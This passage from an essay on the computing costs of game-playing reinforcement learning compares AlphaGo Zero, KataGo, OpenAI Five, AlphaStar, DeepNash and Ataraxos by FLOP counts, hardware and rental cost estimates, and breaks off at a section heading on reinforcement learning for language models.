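TD-Gammon and DQN had to work out from later rewards which actions had been good. AlphaGo Zero's search proposes an improvement at every move, even in games the program loses. The roboticist Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Eric Jang* that the search can make the policy worse if the value estimates are poor. Early in training, the network therefore mostly learns to recognise won and lost positions, and its choice of moves improves later.

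DeepMind ran the method twice. In the three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. In the 40-day run, the program used a network twice as deep, played 29 million games, and then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. DeepMind also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

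Later in 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* introduced AlphaZero, a more general version that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It ran 800 simulations per move during training instead of 1,600, but a full run still took several days on thousands of TPUs, according to Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*.

### How four chips beat forty-eight

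AlphaGo Zero needed a twelfth as many chips to play as AlphaGo Lee, mainly because its network was much better. DeepMind tested the network design separately by training four networks on the same games and pairing each with the same search. One change was to use residual blocks, in which the input to a pair of layers skips past them and is added to their output. During training, the error signal can skip back past the layers too, which makes networks with many layers much easier to train. Residual blocks added more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more, partly because one evaluation replaced two. The better design could therefore account for most of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero.

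AlphaGo Zero also stopped playing quick games to the finish, because the network's own estimates had become good enough. AlphaGo Master, which used essentially the same design and algorithm but with human games and hand-made features, also ran on four TPUs, so self-play did not by itself reduce the hardware needed.

Much of the computation had moved from play to training. During training, the program ran 1,600 simulations for each of about a billion moves or more, and the network learned to predict the results of those searches. By the end, evaluating the network once gave an answer that had previously required a search. Without search, the network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan running on 176 GPUs.

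Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credited hardware for the earlier power savings and algorithms for the more recent ones. In their chart, moving from 176 GPUs to 48 TPUs cut the chips' rated power from over 40,000 watts to about 10,000, and the new algorithm then reduced the number of TPUs to four.

### Was the training run 1,400 or 300,000 times AlexNet?

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) became well known for finding that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. It put AlexNet at about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, which implies about 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's current table lists AlphaGo Zero at only 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup>, about 1,400 times Epoch's figure for AlexNet.

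The two sources generally agree. Their figures for AlexNet are almost the same, and their figures for DQN are 2.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> and 2.8 × 10<sup>15</sup>. They differ on AlphaGo Zero, and an independent count shows where the difference arises.

In the larger network, each of 80 main layers applies 256 filters to 256 channels of input, over a 3-by-3 area around each of the board's 361 points. That is about 426 million operations per layer, or 34 billion to evaluate one position. The smaller network had half as many layers and needed 17 billion. Learning from a position takes three times as much as evaluating it. The count for self-play also needs the length of a game, which the table below takes to be 211 moves on average:

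| | Three-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Positions used for learning | 1.4 billion | 6.3 billion |
| Operations for learning | 7.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | **6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup>** |
| Positions evaluated in self-play | 1.7 trillion | 9.8 trillion |
| Operations for self-play | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | **3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup>** |

Epoch AI's figure exactly matches the computation used for learning in the 40-day run. That fits its published method, which does not include the computation used to produce training examples. OpenAI did not publish its calculation for AlphaGo Zero, but its figure must include self-play. It is about half the count for the 40-day run, which is within the factor of two to three that OpenAI allowed for error. It is five times the count for the three-day run. These counts may be somewhat high, because they assume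 that every simulation needed a new evaluation.

Epoch AI's figure is the right one for comparing how much arithmetic went into adjusting the weights of different networks. The total computing needed to produce AlphaGo Zero also includes self-play, and is between 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> and 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or 300,000 to 700,000 times AlexNet's total. AlexNet had no equivalent of self-play because it learned from existing photographs.

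Whether to count the arithmetic used for playing matters much less for the earlier programs. DQN evaluated one situation to choose an action and then learned from 32 stored situations, so playing took less than 1 percent of its arithmetic. In AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, playing took about 500 times as much arithmetic as learning. Epoch AI's figures for other Go programs need the same caution. Its table lists AlphaGo Lee at 1.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, three times its figure for AlphaGo Zero, although self-play with a full search before every move must have made AlphaGo Zero's total far larger.

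Counting self-play also changes the apparent growth rate of computing use. *AI and compute* found that the computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. The growth from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero matches that rate if self-play is included, but the doubling time is nearly six months if it is not. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

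### The $35 million estimate

A widely repeated estimate that AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million comes from a blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), which was based on the published paper and no inside information. Each move in self-play took about 0.4 seconds on a machine with four TPUs. At 211 moves per game, 4.9 million games would have taken one such machine 13 years. Finishing in three days therefore took about 1,600 machines, or 6,400 TPUs. At Google's rental price of $6.50 per TPU per hour, the three-day run would have cost $3 million. For the 40-day run, the post doubled the time per move because the network was twice as deep, and arrived at $35.4 million.

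An outsider would have paid $35 million in March 2018 to rent enough TPUs to repeat the longer run. That figure excludes salaries, failed attempts and the 64 GPUs used to train the network. It includes Google's profit on the rental, which DeepMind, as a sister company, effectively did not have to pay. The three-day run would have cost less than a tenth as much, and it produced a version that beat the one that had defeated Lee Sedol.

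The run's cost to Google is less certain. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* puts it in the low millions of dollars, and prices for the P100, Nvidia's 2016 data-centre GPU, suggest something similar. If the cards handled 16-bit numbers at 30 to 50 percent of their peak speed and lasted two years, 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations would use up $4 million to $7 million worth of them in 2025 dollars. *AI and compute* implies a lower cost. It estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost under $10 million to buy. The run took 40 days, about a twentieth of a two-year hardware life, which puts its cost at around half a million dollars or less. Google's cost was therefore probably between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million.

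In 1992, AlphaGo Zero's 40-day training run would have taken 700 million years on an IBM Model 340 workstation. It would have used up about $6.7 trillion worth of these machines, roughly the annual output of the US economy at the time. Even if computing were 10,000 times cheaper, as in Schmidhuber's statement, the run would have cost $670 million. AlphaGo Zero became affordable because chips for neural networks improved by much more than that, and because Google had thousands of them.

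Without search, the finished network needs 34 billion operations per move, which the 1992 workstation could have done in about 38 minutes if it had enough memory. At that pace, the network would have played almost as well as the program that beat Fan Hui.

### Repeating the result with less hardware

Other groups soon repeated DeepMind's result. Facebook's ELF OpenGo used 2,000 GPUs for more than a week. Leela Zero, an open-source project, relied on computers lent by volunteers and took more than a year to reach the top level.

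David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street then tried to make training more efficient. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), he reported that his program KataGo reached the level of a strong professional, or perhaps slightly beyond any human, after a week on several dozen GPUs. He estimated that Leela Zero had needed about five times as much self-play computation to reach that level, and 30 to 100 times as much to reach the level of a moderate to strong amateur.

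Some of Wu's changes would work in any game. KataGo ran a full search on only some of its moves and a much quicker one on the rest, so it could finish more games and train on more results with the same amount of computing. Other changes were specific to Go. The network learned to predict who would own each point of the board at the end as well as who would win, which gave it much more information per game. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski had done much the same on a small board in the 1990s.

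Norelli and Panconesi (2021), in *OLIVAW*, wrote that KataGo matched ELF OpenGo's strength with a fiftieth of the computation, but objected that features and targets designed for Go bring back the human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had eliminated. The objection is fair if the goal is a general learning method. It matters less for the cost of a strong Go program, because knowledge that saves computing lowers that cost just as a cheaper chip does.

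The next table compares the costs at rental prices, assuming $2.50 an hour for a data-centre GPU and 36 to 60 GPUs for KataGo.

| Program | Hardware | Time | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, shorter run | about 6,400 TPUs | 3 days | $3 million |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | over a week | over $840,000 |
| KataGo, first published run | several dozen GPUs | a week | $15,000 to $25,000 |

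The programs were not all equally strong, so the table shows only the rough scale of the savings. KataGo appeared less than a year and a half after the AlphaGo Zero paper, far too soon for cheaper hardware to explain a hundredfold difference in cost. Epoch AI lists KataGo at 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, but this figure too probably leaves out self-play, because spread over 36 GPUs for a week it comes to about a trillion operations per second per GPU. That is less than 1 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's V100, the leading data-centre GPU of the time.

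OLIVAW, Norelli and Panconesi's own program, applied AlphaGo Zero's method to the simpler game of Othello. It trained for 30 days on a free cloud service, with 19 people lending their accounts to generate about 50,000 games, and reached the level of the best human players. It saved computing by starting with 100 simulations per move and increasing the number to 400 as the network improved. Conventional programs had already surpassed people at Othello, so the result is better evidence of how much computing the method needs than of how well it can play.

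Jang said that by 2026 a few thousand dollars of rented computing was enough to build a strong Go program, with AI models writing the code. The project page for Jang's *AutoGo* lists four machines with workstation GPUs and reports that AutoGo's best model wins 77 percent of games against the latest stable release of KataGo. Jang recommends starting from human games or games between existing Go programs, to avoid repeating computation that others have already done.

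If "a few thousand dollars" means $3,000, the cost has fallen a thousandfold since the shorter AlphaGo Zero run. Price-performance rose about 37-fold between the P100 in 2016 and Nvidia's GB300 in 2025. Better algorithms and everything else account for the remaining factor of about 27, which is fairly close to the 40-fold reduction in computing that Jang credits to KataGo. The agreement is partly luck, since the costs are rough estimates and the rental prices include different profit margins.

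### Hsu's forecast of brute force

In *Cracking Go*, Hsu predicted that within ten years a machine could play Go at world-champion level using the same brute-force search as Deep Blue. He knew that leading Go programmers rejected the idea, and he defended it with a calculation.

A search can skip many moves once it has found a better alternative, or once a position looks good even after giving the opponent a free move. Hsu estimated that these shortcuts cut the number of moves to examine to about the fourth root of the number available. For Go's 200 or so moves that is fewer than four, so a machine as fast as Deep Blue could look 12 moves ahead. It would still have to work out which stones were alive in each final position, which Hsu thought would take at most about a million further positions if the program reused its conclusions about local fights. The machine would therefore have to be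 a million times faster than Deep Blue. He expected a factor of 100 from modern chip design, another 100 from combining 480 chips, and another 100 from ten years of Moore's law.

Hsu was right about the date, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than nine years after his prediction. Most experts had been more pessimistic. In January 2016, Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) cited predictions that victory over a top professional was at least ten years away. But Hsu was wrong about the method. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, or about 4,000 positions a second, which was 50,000 times fewer than Deep Blue and 25 billion times fewer than Hsu's proposed machine.

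Hsu was right that judging each position would take a great deal of computing. AlphaGo Zero used 17 to 34 billion operations per position, but it used them to run a trained network, whereas Hsu would have used them to search for whether each group of stones would survive. Brute force might also have worked, but nobody built his machine. The hardware for it would probably have arrived late, because GPU price-performance was growing only about 18-fold per decade in those years, not a hundredfold.

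### Brundage's allowance for hardware

Just before the Lee Sedol match, Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI forecasting, asked how much of AlphaGo's advance was due to hardware. His *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) pointed out that DeepMind had tested the same program on machines of very different sizes. With a single GPU it rated about 2,200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, the best earlier programs. With 280 GPUs it rated well over 3,000, so hardware alone had taken it from amateur to professional level.

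AlphaGo also looked less sudden compared with the earlier trend. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and expected them to surpass people in four years, about one year too early. Progress then slowed, but just before AlphaGo appeared, programs from Facebook and the makers of Zen were improving quickly again because they had added neural networks. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the trend, and that its large team and unusual hardware could explain much of the lead.

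His comparison is a useful correction to the headlines, but he went too far in doubting the importance of the policy and value networks. In DeepMind's tests on identical hardware, a single-machine version of AlphaGo with both the value network and quick random games won at least 95 percent of its games against versions that used only one of them, an advantage of about 500 Elo points. A larger machine also helped only a program that could turn extra computing into better play.

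The later versions strengthen the case for algorithms. AlphaGo Zero was over 1,400 Elo points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, though it played on only four TPUs, a twelfth as many. Its advance therefore looks larger after adjusting for the hardware used in play, but smaller after adjusting for the hardware used in training, because training its network took thousands of TPUs.

Brundage also argued that nobody could have built a superhuman Go program with AlphaGo's algorithms ten or twenty years earlier. The training costs broadly support this. Training AlphaGo's first version took about a month on 50 GPUs in 2015. By Schmidhuber's rule that computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years, the same run would have cost 100 times as much in 2005, or as much as a month on 5,000 GPUs at 2015 prices. A very rich company could have paid for that once, but it would have had to do so before anyone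 had shown that deep networks could play Go.

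## Dota 2, StarCraft II and Stratego: games with hidden information

Dota 2, StarCraft II and Stratego all hide part of the position from each player, and the first programs to play them well used enormous amounts of computing. DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, cost roughly $3 million to $4.5 million to train at 2025 prices, while a later, stronger program, Ataraxos, cost less than $8,000. Newer chips account for only about a factor of six in the saving. The largest part came from learning methods that needed 34 times fewer games.

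### Bluffs, long games and thousands of actions

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on one side of a ten-by-ten board. The opponent can see where the pieces stand but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy's flag.

A Go program can look for the best move in a position, but in Stratego there is often no single best move, because a predictable player gives away information. If a player advanced only strong pieces, the opponent would soon learn to avoid every piece that advanced. A good player therefore sometimes bluffs by advancing a weak piece, and the value of a bluff depends on how often the player tries it.

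Matching pennies is the simplest game of this kind. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. The safest strategy is to choose at random with equal odds, but a program that learns by self-play may never settle on it. If one side favours heads, the other learns to exploit that, so the first switches to tails, and the two can keep cycling this way. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

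Looking ahead also takes more computation when information is hidden. Strong poker programs track every hand a player might hold, which is practical in Texas hold'em because there are only 1,326. A Stratego player can arrange the pieces in about 1.4 × 10<sup>33</sup> ways. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give the number as 10<sup>66</sup>, but that is the number for both players' arrangements combined.

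Dota 2 adds two further difficulties: long games and a very large choice of actions. Two teams of five heroes fight in real time, each trying to destroy a building in the other's base, and each team sees only the area around its own units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, played the game. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the program acted on every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 150 moves in Go. At each decision it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, while a player has about 250 in Go and at most 18 in an Atari game. Random exploration seldom finds a good action among so many. The final result also gives very little information about any single decision, because it depends on thousands of them.

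A long game also requires a learner to care about distant rewards. Berner and colleagues measured how far ahead their program looked by its horizon:

**H = T / (1 − γ)**

An agent's horizon, roughly how far ahead it takes rewards into account, is T/(1 − γ), where T is the time between decisions and γ is the discount applied to future rewards at each decision. DQN's settings on Atari give a horizon of about seven seconds. OpenAI Five used a horizon of about three minutes for much of its training, and its play improved further when OpenAI raised the horizon to between six and twelve minutes.

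### From one game to thousands at once

A program that needs experience from billions of decisions can't collect it from one copy of the game. DeepMind's first solution was Gorila, a version of DQN spread over more than a hundred machines. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran 100 copies of the game, each with an actor that played and a learner that calculated how the network's weights should change. The learners sent these changes to 31 other machines that held the shared network. Gorila beat ordinary DQN in 41 of 49 games and reached DQN's scores about ten times faster in most of them. Training was faster but didn't cost less, because the speedup took over a hundred machines.

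The next method needed far less hardware. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) ran 16 actor-learners on the 16 cores of one ordinary processor, with no graphics card. Their best method, A3C, beat the leading Atari programs of the day with half the training time. It didn't need experience replay, DQN's memory of past frames, because the actor-learners were in different situations at any moment and their combined experience was already varied.

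A3C trains a policy together with an estimate of future reward. Suppose the program predicts that a situation will bring 5 points. Over the next few steps it earns 2 points and reaches a situation where it predicts 4 more. Ignoring the discount, the total is 6, which is 1 more than first predicted. This difference is called the advantage. Training makes the actions taken more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

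A3C's success on an ordinary CPU shows how poorly DQN had used its GPU. But larger networks still needed GPUs. *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (2016) introduced a version of A3C that used both a CPU and a GPU and ran much faster than the CPU-only version. Its learning was less stable because the network had often changed between choosing an action and learning from it.

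Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, found a better division of labour. Their actors run the game and send whole sequences of situations, actions and rewards to a central learner, which trains on large batches on a GPU. Nobody has to wait for the slowest game. The actors' copies of the network are always slightly out of date, so the learner corrects for the difference. It multiplies the effect of each experience by

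**ρ = min(ρ̄, π / μ)**

where μ is the probability with which the actor chose the action, π is the probability the learner would now give it, and ρ̄ is a cap. If the actor chose an action with probability 40 percent and the learner would now choose it 20 percent of the time, the experience counts half. The cap stops a few unusual actions from dominating the update.

Espeholt and colleagues measured how many frames each design processed per second in two 3D environments. Dividing by the number of processors shows where the bottleneck was:

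| System | Processors | GPUs | Frames per second | Per processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, one machine | 64 | 0 | 6,500–9,000 | 100–140 |
| Synchronised version of A3C, one machine | 48 | 1 | 5,500–13,000 | 115–270 |
| IMPALA, one machine | 48 | 1 | 21,000–24,000 | 440–500 |
| A3C, many machines | 200 | 0 | 46,000–50,000 | 230–250 |
| IMPALA, many machines | 500 | 1 | 250,000 | 500 |

In the synchronised version, every copy of the game waits for the slowest, which is why its speed varies so much between environments. IMPALA's output per processor hardly changed between 48 processors and 500, so a single GPU from 2016 could keep up with all 500, and only the number of processors running the game limited the speed. At 250,000 frames a second, the 200 million frames that DQN saw in each Atari game would take 13 minutes.

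That holds for a small network. With a very deep network, learning becomes the slow part, and IMPALA can then spread the learner over several GPUs as well. The bottleneck, and therefore the kind of hardware worth buying, depends on how much computing the game needs compared with the network.

### OpenAI Five's ten months of training

OpenAI Five had 159 million weights, about 230 times as many as the 2013 DQN. About 84 percent of the weights were in a single recurrent layer that gave the program a memory of what it had seen. This layer was a long short-term memory, a design that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997 to keep error signals from fading. The network did not have many layers, so it counts as very deep by Schmidhuber's definition only because training sent the error back through 16 successive time steps.

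OpenAI trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 method related to A3C. PPO limits how much one update can change the policy by maximising

**min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)**

where A is the advantage and r is the action's new probability divided by its old one. If ε is 0.2 and a good action had a probability of 10 percent, the update gains nothing by raising it above 12 percent. This keeps one lucky batch of games from ruining the policy.

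The program played 80 percent of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones, so that it could still beat earlier strategies. OpenAI also gave it smaller rewards for events such as collecting resources, and found these important for learning. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy. The program supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed a few items that would have let it control several units at once.

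During OpenAI Five's training, ordinary processors ran the games, one group of GPUs chose the actions, and a second group of up to 1,536 GPUs updated the network. Each of these three jobs accounted for about 30 percent of the cost, and overheads made up the rest. OpenAI Five evaluated the network only once per decision, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which used nearly all its computation for playing.

Training depended heavily on fresh data. At first, the machines playing the game sent in complete games, which could be hours old by the time they were used for learning, and the resulting updates were often useless or harmful. OpenAI then had the machines send about 34 seconds of play at a time. In its small-scale tests, using each piece of experience two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the program from becoming competent at all. DQN had used each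 experience eight times or more. PPO is simpler to run on thousands of machines, but it can't reuse experience as much, so OpenAI had to pay for a constant supply of new games.

More machines also brought diminishing returns. An eightfold increase in batch size, which needs about eight times as many machines, made early training only about 2.5 times faster. The larger system therefore used about three times as much machine time to reach the same level. OpenAI accepted this to get a result in two months instead of five or more.

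OpenAI Five trained for 180 days between June 2018 and April 2019. On 13 April 2019, it beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4 percent of them, though the human team abandoned the game in more than 40 percent of those wins. It lost the other 42 games to 29 teams.

Epoch AI lists the run at 6.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, matching OpenAI's figure, which counts only the GPUs that updated the network. Choosing the actions probably added about a third, since evaluating a network takes a third as many operations as learning from the same example. The GPUs that chose the actions cost as much as the ones that updated the network despite doing less arithmetic, presumably because they worked in small batches and had to keep pace with the games.

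### What Rerun saved

During those ten months, OpenAI kept changing the program, and the makers of Dota 2 kept changing the game. Restarting training after each change would have been too expensive, so OpenAI modified the partly trained network more than twenty times, a process it called surgery. When it added neurons, for example, it set their outgoing weights to zero so that the larger network at first behaved exactly like the old one.

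After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a new network from scratch with the final design and version of the game. This run, called Rerun, took two months and 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about a fifth of the computation used to train the original. The new network won over 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

The fivefold saving came from starting with the right design, which OpenAI had to find during the original run while training was already under way. Some of that run's computation went into a smaller network, some into older versions of the game, and some into settings that OpenAI later improved. Berner and colleagues also think that surgery left the original network stuck at a lower level than a fresh one could reach. Cheaper hardware doesn't explain the saving, because both totals count operations, and neither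 does a new learning algorithm, because both runs used PPO.

Developing OpenAI Five took more computing than OpenAI's total, which leaves out small experiments and false starts. Berner and colleagues advise taking the figure for the original run "with a large grain of salt". Even so, Rerun is rare evidence of how much more computing a first success can take than a repetition.

OpenAI did not publish a cost. Rerun's batch size implies that it used 512 GPUs for learning. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, those GPUs would have cost about $1.7 million for two months, and the whole system about $5.6 million. The original run would have cost roughly $29 million on the same basis. Both totals could be off by a factor of two or three.

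### AlphaStar and human games

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and command armies on a map they can only partly see. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, then improved by reinforcement learning. DeepMind reported that the finished program reached Grandmaster level, the top league of the public ladder, with all three of the game's races, and ranked above 99.8 percent of rated players.

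Ordinary self-play was not enough because StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league of 12 agents. Some tried to beat every opponent, while others looked for weaknesses in particular agents, which the main agents then had to fix. During training, the network that estimated the chance of winning also received information hidden from the player, which made its feedback more accurate. The finished program did not need this information because only the policy chooses actions.

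Each AlphaStar agent trained on 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs for 44 days. Epoch AI lists AlphaStar at 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, more than any earlier system in its table, although the table leaves out AlphaGo Zero's self-play.

AlphaStar began by imitating human games. The version trained only on those games already ranked above 84 percent of players, a level that random exploration might have taken a very long time to reach. In StarCraft a player must build an economy before building an army, and random actions rarely do either well. But nobody has trained a full league from scratch to the same strength, so the saving in computing has not been measured. OpenAI Five learned without human games and used less computing than AlphaStar, but the games, hardware and rewards differed too much for a useful comparison. OpenAI Five also had human help, in the form of scripts for buying items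 and rewards for collecting resources. AlphaStar's training used statistics from human games to guide similar choices, such as the order in which to construct buildings.

### DeepNash and the circles of self-play

DeepNash learned Stratego in 2022 with no human games and no search. Its main innovation was a way to stop self-play from going round in circles. The program keeps a fixed reference policy and changes the reward for its own moves to

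**r − η log(π / π<sub>ref</sub>)**

where r is the ordinary reward, π is the probability of the chosen move under the current policy, and π<sub>ref</sub> is its probability under the reference. DeepNash set η at 0.2. If the reference makes an attack 10 percent of the time and the current policy makes it 40 percent of the time, the attack costs 0.28 points, compared with 1 point for winning the game. A similar term with the opposite sign applies to the opponent's moves.

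This penalty keeps both players close enough to the reference for their strategies to settle. The result isn't yet an equilibrium of the real game, so the program makes it the new reference and starts again. Repeating this leads to a Nash equilibrium in theory, but a neural network only approximates each step, and Perolat and colleagues added several rules to remove occasional blunders.

DeepNash, a Stratego program, trained on 1,024 TPUs, of which 768 updated the network and 256 played games. It learned from 5.5 billion games, over 7.21 million updates of 768 games each. It beat earlier Stratego programs nearly every time and won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon, where it ranked third.

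The ranking makes DeepNash look stronger than it was. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most players had left Gravon by then and only 25 appear in its final ranking for 2022. The opponents did not know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. DeepNash was an expert, but not the best player in the world. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players who played it.

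### Ataraxos beats the champion

Sokota and colleagues then built Ataraxos on university hardware. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and a record number of titles in several other competitions. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against visitors.

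Ataraxos uses one network to arrange its pieces, another to move them and a third to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples likely arrangements from the third network and plays out each possible move for 40 turns. It then shifts its policy towards the moves that did best. This search takes about 1.3 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, and adds roughly 120 Elo points, equivalent to winning two games in three against the version without search.

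The first two networks were trained on 16 H100s for a week, and the third on 4 H100s for four days. DeepNash's corresponding author recalled that its training took two to three months on third-generation TPUs, which gives the estimate of $3 million to $4.5 million. That estimate relies on memory, but an error of a month would hardly change the comparison.

### Where a 500-fold saving came from

Sokota and colleagues estimate that Ataraxos's reinforcement learning cost about a 500th as much as DeepNash's. They used 2025 rental prices for both, so the gap doesn't reflect a general fall in prices between the two projects, but it does still reflect the difference between the chips. The estimates imply about $2 an hour for a TPU from 2018 and $2.60 for an H100, which has about eight times the peak speed with 16-bit numbers. At those prices, a dollar bought about six times as much arithmetic on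 the newer chip.

The other factors follow from the published totals:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Fewer games: 163 million against 5.5 billion | 34 |
| More peak arithmetic per dollar from newer chips | about 6 |
| Less peak chip capacity used per game | 2 to 3 |
| **All three together** | **about 430 to 640** |

Without the newer chips, Ataraxos would have cost perhaps $50,000, still far less than DeepNash. Most of the difference in cost therefore came from Ataraxos learning more from each game.

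One reason is better control of learning. Ataraxos uses a penalty to hold its policy near random play, instead of repeatedly replacing its reference policy. The penalty weakens over time, and the updates shrink with it. Strong penalties and large updates produce quick progress at the start, while weak penalties and small updates allow fine adjustments later. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast but stopped varying its play, and opponents could exploit it. When they weakened it too slowly, the program never reached its full strength.

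Ataraxos also learns from only the quarter of its moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative, because a move that turned out as expected provides little information. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster. More surprisingly, the program also learned more from each game, and Sokota and colleagues don't know why.

In their tests, the program became weaker when they removed the filter, the falling penalty or the falling size of updates. They changed one part at a time without adjusting the others, so the tests don't show how much each part contributed to the factor of 34. Some of that factor may also come from knowledge of the game. Ataraxos's inputs record which pieces have threatened, avoided or protected others, which in Stratego gives strong clues to what a piece is. DeepNash had a simpler record of the last 40 moves. As with KataGo, such features reduce the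 computing needed but make the method less general.

The small last factor in the table covers everything that made better use of the chips, including the filter, the choice of network and a faster simulator. The filter alone could account for the whole factor. The network was small, with 14.7 million weights for choosing moves, because Sokota and colleagues found that a larger one learned more from each game but took too long to train.

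Counting operations gives another check. The move network applies its weights to 93 inputs, one for each usable square and one for the predicted result, so evaluating a position takes about 2.7 billion operations. Playing 208 billion moves therefore took about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, and learning from 50 billion of them took about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup>. The total of 10<sup>21</sup> is about a tenth of what the 16 chips could have done at peak speed. Learning took about a thirtieth as many operations as it did in Rerun.

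Even this economical method depended on cheap hardware. Performing 10<sup>21</sup> operations would have taken an IBM Model 340 two million years at its full benchmark speed and used up about $20 billion worth of workstations in 1992 dollars. With computing 10,000 times cheaper, the run would still have cost $2 million. Ataraxos relies on older ideas. It limits its updates in the same way as PPO and estimates its advantages with a version of TD(λ), the 1988 rule that trained TD-Gammon.

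### Simulators on graphics processors

Sokota and colleagues also moved the game onto the GPU. In most earlier systems, ordinary processors ran the games and sent the results to the GPUs. Ataraxos runs 1,536 games on each GPU, alongside the network that plays them. To save memory, the simulator keeps a compact history and rebuilds the network's bulky inputs from it when training requires them, rather than storing those inputs for every past position.

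They designed the simulator to play about 10 million moves a second. Training used 208 billion moves in a week, which is only about 344,000 a second, or 21,500 per GPU. The simulator therefore needed at most a few percent of the time, and the networks took most of the rest, so a faster simulator would have saved almost no time.

How much a GPU simulator saves depends on what share of the cost went to running the game. If that share is *s*, a free simulator would reduce the total cost by a factor of

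**1 / (1 − s)**

If running the games had cost nothing, OpenAI Five would have been cheaper by a factor of only 1.4, because the processors running them took 30 percent of the budget. DeepNash used a quarter of its TPUs for playing, so free games would have made it at most a quarter cheaper to train. The simulator therefore accounts for only a small part of the 500-fold difference in cost, although it let a university group manage without thousands of processors.

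The saving is much larger when the network is small and the game takes a lot of computing to simulate. IMPALA needed 500 processors to keep one GPU busy. If a processor rents for 5 cents an hour and the GPU for $2.50, the processors account for about 90 percent of the cost, and removing them would make training up to 11 times cheaper. The real saving would be smaller because the GPU would have to run the simulation as well as the learning.

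Robotics often fits this description, because a small network can control a robot, but simulating the robot's joints and contacts takes a lot of arithmetic. The writer Gwern's bibliography, the *‘RL scaling’ directory*, shows how quickly researchers took up the idea. Its entries for 2021 include Isaac Gym, which simulates robot physics on GPUs, and Megaverse, which simulates 3D worlds at a million experiences per second. Another 2021 paper, whose title gives the training time as "minutes", used thousands of parallel simulations to teach robots to walk.

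Some games are harder to move to a GPU. Stratego's rules are short, and a GPU can simulate thousands of boards in step. Dota 2's rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code written for ordinary processors. Each of OpenAI's games ran at half the normal speed and produced fewer than four decisions a second for each hero. OpenAI would have needed about 90,000 copies of Dota 2 to match the number of moves that Ataraxos simulated on 16 GPUs, if all ten heroes' simultaneous decisions count as one move.

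## Reinforcement learning on language models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to raise a language model's score on a hard school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The run cost about $202,000 in computing, less than a hundredth of the estimate for OpenAI Five. But it started from a network that had cost about $5.6 million to train on text, and it would almost certainly have failed if it had started from random weights.

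### Writing, scoring and adjusting

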